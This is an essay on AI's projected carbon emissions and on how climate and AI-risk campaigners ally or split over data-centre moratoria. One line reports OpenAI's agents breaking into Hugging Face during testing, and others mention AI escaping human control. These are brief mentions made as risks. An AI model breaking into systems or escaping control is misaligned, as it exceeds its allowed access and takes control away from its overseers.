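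In the milder future, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes to annual emissions by 2100 and wider economic growth adds 12.8 billion. Useful applications of AI cut emissions by only about 8 billion, which leaves a net increase of 14.4 billion. In the industrial-revolution future, growth adds 21.2 billion tonnes and computing adds 40.4 billion, roughly as much as all human activity emits today. AI is so profitable in that future that at first it draws investment away from the rest of the economy, temporarily lowering emissions from those other sectors.

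To offset its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy (emissions per dollar of output) by about 28% in the milder future and 90% in the other. That is like the whole world going from Cambodia's present carbon intensity to Greece's in the first case, and from Pakistan's to Sweden's in the second. Even the highest estimate by Stern and colleagues falls short of 28%, because it is a saving of 24% in sectors that produce only about half of all emissions.

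### How far to trust the result

Even without the added AI, yearly emissions in the model rise to 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100 and warming reaches 3.4°C. Down To Earth reports that the IEA projects less warming, 2.5°C to 2.9°C, and that under the policies governments have announced, it expects coal and oil use to peak around 2030. If the world is cleaner than Ye, Tol and Wang assume, each dollar of growth from AI will cause less warming than in their model.

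The figure of 40.4 billion tonnes from computing is particularly doubtful. Data centres run on electricity, which is easier to clean up than steel or aviation. The economists allow for this until 2050, but after that they assume that AI's emissions per dollar of capital fall no faster than those of the wider economy. In the industrial-revolution scenario, warming depends more on how quickly AI's own carbon intensity falls than on how much its applications reduce emissions.

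Someone who expects AI to solve climate change could object that the model may underestimate AI's effect on clean energy. In the model, AI more than doubles economic growth but avoids at most a tenth of emissions. An AI that transformed every industry might also transform clean energy, for example by making fusion cheap. The IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes also excludes breakthroughs, so neither estimate rules them out. But cheap fusion plants would still have to replace existing power stations, and cheap energy would also increase growth.

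The growth effect may also be smaller than in the model. The IEA expects AI to boost growth mainly in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, where extra output needs relatively little energy. It also finds that energy policy affects energy demand far more than AI-driven growth does.

The model is therefore more convincing as a warning about weak climate policy than as a forecast. It accounts for what people will do with the extra wealth from AI, which the favourable estimates leave out when they compare AI's useful applications with the electricity it uses.

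### Why stronger climate policy favours more AI

Ye, Tol and Wang find that adding a 2°C limit on warming raises the best rate of investment in AI, even though AI pollutes. By 2100, the rate rises from 3.3% of the world's output to 3.7% in the milder of their two futures, and from 5.1% to 12.7% in the other.

This happens because AI earns its return by making the whole economy more productive, and warming damages that economy. With weak climate policy, the climate damage that AI causes cancels out about a fifth of its economic gains in the milder future and a quarter in the other. With the carbon tax that maximises welfare, it cancels out only 3.6% in the milder future and 1.1% in the other. Limiting warming therefore increases the gains from AI, which gives people more reason to invest in it.

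A 2°C limit would stop AI from adding to peak warming, but AI would make the limit more expensive to meet. The carbon price needed in 2050 is $222 a tonne without the added AI, $226 with the milder kind and $677 with the industrial-revolution kind. Even in a much richer world, a government might find it politically very hard to keep to the limit at $677 a tonne.

If the finding is correct, success for climate advocates would strengthen the economic case for more AI, which is one way they could set back AI-risk advocates. But the effect is largest near the end of the century, and a company deciding whether to train a frontier model in 2027 is unlikely to consider how warming will affect its profits in 2100.

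The finding also depends on the model leaving out the dangers that worry AI-risk advocates. AI in the model cannot escape human control or kill anyone, so the planner has no reason to go slowly. The model also leaves out inequality and treats AI as a single kind of capital, so it does not distinguish a weather model from a frontier system.

Jones's rule for weighing growth against extinction gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. In the industrial-revolution future, AI raises growth in 2100 by 2.3 percentage points. If a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, that extra growth justifies an extinction risk of at most 2.3/6, or about 0.4% a year. If the risk were higher, the best rate of investment in this kind of AI would be zero under any climate policy.

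### A two-year delay

Suppose a pause delays all of AI's effects on emissions by two years. By 2100, the world will have missed the last two years of those effects. If AI would have been cutting emissions by 5 billion tonnes a year by then, the delay adds about 10 billion tonnes to total emissions. If AI would have been raising emissions, the delay lowers the total.

The table illustrates this for each estimate, using 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, and is not a forecast. The first three rows assume that the net savings projected for 2035 continue unchanged until 2100. The fourth is a hypothetical case in which emissions would stay at 40 billion tonnes a year without AI, and AI ends them completely.

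| Estimate | AI's net effect on yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | Effect of a two-year delay on total emissions (billion tonnes) | Effect of the delay on warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025 savings, 2026 data-centre emissions) | −1.05 | +2.1 | +0.001°C |
| Stern and colleagues, least favourable | −1.6 | +3.2 | +0.001°C |
| Stern and colleagues, most favourable | −5.0 | +10 | +0.005°C |
| AI ends all emissions | −40 | +80 | +0.036°C |
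| Ye, Tol and Wang, like earlier information technology | +14.4 | −29 | −0.013°C |
| Ye, Tol and Wang, like an industrial revolution | +49.3 | −99 | −0.044°C |

The estimates differ on whether a delay would help the climate, but all the effects are small. Even if AI were certain to solve climate change completely, waiting two more years for it would add less than 0.04°C of warming, roughly what two years of carbon dioxide emissions now cause. That would still be a real harm, since it would affect billions of people for centuries. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at around 10%, and thinks two years of safety work would noticeably reduce it, could reasonably accept that harm, but someone who shares Ng's tiny estimate of the risk would not.

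A delay would matter more if it lasted decades or led people to abandon a useful technology. A 20-year delay would multiply the figures in the first four rows by ten, and 0.36°C is too much warming for a climate advocate to dismiss.

A pause that covered only the training of frontier models would have a smaller effect than the table shows, because people could keep using existing models and building data centres. Shutting down data centres would reduce emissions more directly, but only slightly. At the annual emissions the IEA projects for 2035, shutting down every data centre in the world for two years would avoid 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.0003°C of warming.

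## Where the two movements ally and where they part

Data centres have become the main issue on which climate advocates and AI-risk advocates campaign for the same thing, although shutting down every data centre in the world would barely affect warming. Climate groups have done most of the organising so far, mostly for reasons unrelated to the risk of losing control of AI.

### From the Green New Deal to data centres

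The Green New Deal Network, an American coalition of climate, labour and social justice groups, closed down on 31 December 2025. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that its director of campaigns, Saul Levin, went on to fight AI data centres. He started a group chat for local opponents that now has about 350 members in 40 states. Local branches of the Sunrise Movement, which made the Green New Deal famous in 2018 by storming Nancy Pelosi's office, have campaigned against data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing. In June 2026 Seattle's city council unanimously suspended approvals for large new data centres after the climate group 350 Seattle and others pressed for it.

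Data centres matter more to a state's emissions than to the world's. In Washington State, new gas infrastructure for data centres could add 13.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 14% of the state's current emissions. State law requires a 95% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050.

The other attraction is that campaigners can win. Climate policy stalled after President Trump's re-election, while opponents of data centres blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth nearly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Nivi Achanta, who runs a climate group in Seattle, told Yoder that the local campaign was "a very good on-ramp" for people who felt powerless.

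The national campaign began in December 2025, when about 230 groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium* notes that the signers were generally the most progressive green groups. Six months later, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a second letter with more than 520 signers, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy did not sign.

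Europeans followed in the autumn. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* describes a campaign by more than 100 organisations in 15 countries, including Greenpeace UK and Extinction Rebellion Bristol. They want an immediate, temporary halt to new large data centres while governments write stronger rules, and they planned protests in eight countries for 6 and 7 November 2026.

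### The reasons campaigners give

The December letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists five harms: electricity use, water use, climate change, higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It does not mention losing control of AI, and no AI-risk organisation signed it. It also names cryptocurrency as a cause of the building boom, although sites that only mine cryptocurrency pose no AI risk. The June letter repeated this description of the threat.

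The U.S. Senate text of Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill, by contrast, opens with ten warnings by or about prominent people. Six concern jobs, and one is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. Only one mentions electricity, and none mentions water or the climate. Environmental concerns appear later, among the conditions for ending the moratorium.

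| Reason | December 2025 letter | Senate bill | European campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water | Yes | Only as something companies must report | Yes |
| Climate or the wider environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or extinction | No | Yes | Not among the reasons TechRadar reports |

Politicians also stress different parts of the bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and lists "the future of humanity" among the things AI must not threaten. Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists "long-term economic and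 social stability" instead, though she also speaks of existential harm to society. The day she introduced it, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national moratorium. *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, 2026) gives his reasons as power bills, air and water.

Opponents see the mixture of reasons as a sign of bad faith. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, accuses the bill's sponsors of choosing the moratorium first and then collecting unrelated fears to justify it. People can have several good reasons for one policy, but the mixture makes this moratorium very hard to end. Under the bill, construction could not resume until Congress had passed laws that met every condition, including union jobs at new data centres. Even if researchers learned how to control AI, the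 ban would continue until Congress had passed laws meeting the other conditions.

The AI safety condition is also weaker than many AI-risk advocates would want. The government would have to approve AI products before release, but a dangerous system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Why some AI-risk advocates stay out

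PauseAI has urged its supporters to protest at data centres alongside climate activists. Most other AI-risk organisations do not seem to have said publicly whether they would join such an alliance, and the published arguments against joining come from individuals.

Andy Masley is best known for disputing claims about how much water and energy AI uses, but he is also very worried about advanced AI. He has made the fullest case that the backlash against data centres is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he is not confident about it. AI companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knows no local campaign has blocked one of them. Most of the blocked projects would have run finished models for customers. Blocking them makes AI slower and more expensive to use while the training that worries him continues.

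He also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Multiplying that by 50 states gives only 10 to 21 days. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a March 2026 essay, suggests that a one-year national freeze might delay frontier AI by some months. Both figures are rough guesses and may miss an indirect effect. Customers' payments help fund training, so a shortage of data centres to serve customers could eventually slow training too.

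Masley also worries that voters will treat a data-centre ban as the toughest possible position on AI. A politician who has voted for one may see no need to regulate the models themselves. If opposition pushes companies into many smaller buildings, inspectors would also find it harder to see who is training what, which would weaken any later agreement to pause.

The March essay focuses on reputation, warning that the moratorium could link AI safety with left-wing populism and weak environmental arguments about water, and so make later regulation harder to pass. That risk has fallen somewhat since conservatives joined the opposition. Humans First, an activist group that former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene supports, called a national day of protest against data centres for 18 July.

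Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. Sanders's bill roughly fits that description, since it would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Masley's objections therefore apply much more to local and state campaigns than to the bill. The March essay also objects that an American freeze would do nothing to slow China, but it appeared before the bill's text, and the export ban partly answers that objection.

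Other AI-risk advocates would join for tactical reasons. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* does not support a moratorium as good policy, but could tolerate parts of one in return for a stronger political bloc against AI. The risk for these advocates is that their allies may mean something else by the same words. The American group Dream.Org's petition for the Sanders bill, titled *Congress*, uses the slogan "Pause AI", but the safeguards it wants during the pause are for neighbourhoods and the environment.

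### If the data centres ran on clean power

Clean electricity would remove most of the climate objection to data centres but none of the AI-risk objection, because a model that can escape human control is equally dangerous whatever source of electricity was used to train it.

In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a survey of 5,428 people, voters supported data centres that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and respondents did not have to weigh noise, water or AI risk at the same time. In its later *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), liberal Democrats and college-educated women were among the groups that switch to supporting data centres if they run on clean power, joining men who support them however they are powered. Voters in rural counties with disputed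 projects remain less supportive.

Climate groups already disagree about whether running data centres on clean power is enough. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club told Yoder that data centres "can and should be powered with renewable energy". Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch replied that clean power does not solve the problem if it comes at other people's expense. As an example, he said Amazon had outbid a utility in Washington State for an enormous solar farm in Oregon, and the utility still needed power.

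Meyer's objection does not apply to new projects that nobody else would have paid for. Requiring data centres to bring their own new clean power could therefore satisfy many climate advocates, and it would be popular. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found in *Climate Change in the American Mind* that 74% of registered voters support requiring new data centres to offset their electricity use by putting solar panels on local homes and insulating them.

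Under the Sanders bill, climate groups could not make that deal alone, because the moratorium would continue until Congress had also dealt with AI safety. State governments can make such a deal. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has offered developers faster permits and tax incentives if they meet a set of standards, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). If a state's standards included new clean power, climate groups would have a reason to support the project, but PauseAI would not.

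### If the data centres moved

When one place refuses a data centre, the developer often goes elsewhere. Masley's impression is that the big AI companies mostly do not fight local opposition, and he notes that when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. Moving the project satisfies residents who objected to the noise or the view, but it may not advance either movement's aims.

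For climate advocates, the effect of moving a data centre depends on where it goes. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Supplying it from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would produce about 350,000 tonnes a year. Moving it to a country where coal plants supplied the power at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour would raise the total to nearly 800,000 tonnes. On a grid with plenty of spare hydropower, the total could fall almost to zero.

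Moving chips abroad would not address the concerns of AI-risk advocates, because the same chips can train the same model anywhere. It could even increase the risk by putting the chips beyond the reach of American regulators. The export ban in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent such a move, and it is one of the few parts of the bill that both movements have a clear reason to want.

### Faster permits

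Slow permitting can delay clean energy projects. SunZia, a transmission line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, got final federal approval about 17 years after it was proposed. A law that shortened such delays would help the climate, but it could also help data centres, which need power quickly.

Yoder cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres could account for about a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. If a permitting law made another 90 terawatt-hours a year available and data centres took a third of it, they would get 30 terawatt-hours and other users would get 60. Only part of the data centres' share would go to training frontier models. The law would speed up AI somewhat, but an AI-risk advocate who opposed it would be holding back a lot of clean power to prevent a small amount of training.

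Climate advocates disagree among themselves about permits. In 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso proposed a bill that would have made power lines easier to approve but also required more oil and gas lease sales. Clean-energy companies supported it, many environmental groups opposed it, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate.

Climate and AI-risk advocates can both oppose bills that speed up only data centres. Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress* reports that more than 200 groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, sent a letter asking a House committee to reject a package that would fast-track data centres' financing, permits and construction and give them priority in connecting to the grid. AI-risk advocates could have signed that letter without contradicting themselves.

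Governments can also treat power plants and data centres separately. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state finished an audit. He could do this without stopping wind or solar farms from connecting. A permitting law for power lines and a separate limit on large data centres would give both movements most of what they want.

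### Do the same people worry about both?

If people who worry about climate change also tended to support slowing AI, the two movements could draw support from the same people. Surveys that ask the same people about both are hard to find, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from questions about data centres.

Opposition to data centres does not simply follow worry about the climate. Leiserowitz and colleagues interviewed 930 registered voters in April 2026, with a margin of error of three points, and found that 58% opposed a data centre in their area. Only 11% of conservative Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the government, compared with 36% of liberal and moderate Republicans. Yet 53% of conservative Republicans opposed local data centres, compared with 44% of liberal and moderate Republicans (Spotlight PA, 2026). The subgroups are small, so some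 of that gap could be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that climate worry drives Republican opposition.

The opposition also doesn't seem to come mainly from fear of AI. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested two versions of a question about building data centres in the United States. When the question mentioned AI, 55% were opposed; when it did not, 51% were. For data centres in people's own area, the wording made almost no difference. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that local opposition rose 12 points in a few months, to 61%, while people's broader views of AI stayed the same.

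Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) nevertheless interprets the local disputes as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Masley disagrees, citing a poll in which people could write their own reasons for opposing data centres and very few mentioned catastrophic risk. The survey results fit his interpretation better. Even if people were uneasy about AI all along, that would not explain why opposition to data centres rose so quickly. AI-risk advocates who join these campaigns will find many people who oppose construction, but will still have to persuade most of them about the danger from AI.

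### Competition for attention

The two causes could also hinder each other by competing for attention. The nearest experimental evidence concerns rival worries about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which sampled 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Those who read about the threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result in support of the general claim that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another.

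The experiment included no questions about climate change, and reading a headline takes only a few seconds. People can easily worry about two things, but an organiser who spends the week fighting a data centre has no time that week to campaign for a power line. Levin and the Sunrise branches have moved effort into the new cause. It is unclear whether this reduced other climate work, since their previous campaign had already lost momentum.

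Legislators have even less time. If Congress passes one large AI bill in the next two years, AI-risk advocates will care a great deal whether it covers data centers or AI models.

### How opponents group the two movements

Some opponents don't distinguish between the two movements. In autumn 2025, Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he described a modern Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. He argued that people who fear catastrophe may accept a world government that promises safety and then halts progress. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto had already lumped the two causes together.

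Andreessen was still grouping his opponents together in July 2026. According to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, he amplified a thread alleging that Humans First was really a socialist outfit. The thread cited an article claiming that effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has produced much AI-risk work, had infiltrated the right. Staunch conservatives ran Humans First, which was protesting in places such as Alabama and Wyoming.

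Thunberg and Yudkowsky have asked for quite different things. At Davos in January 2020, Thunberg and other young activists called for an immediate end to fossil fuel subsidies and to investment in fossil fuel exploration and extraction. In 2022 she said it would be a mistake for Germany to close working nuclear reactors if that meant burning more coal. She has also protested against a Norwegian wind farm on land where Sámi people herd reindeer. She is not enthusiastic about new technology and distrusts plans that rely on technology nobody has yet built at scale, but she does not demand that all science stop.

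In an essay for Time in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He does not fear weather models or better batteries, and he considered allowing AI trained only for biology and biotechnology, as long as the exception did not complicate the law.

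Thiel's fear of a world government has some basis in Yudkowsky's case, because a worldwide ban would need inspectors with power over computing in every country. It has much less basis in Thunberg's, because a single government can stop licensing oil fields, and several have.
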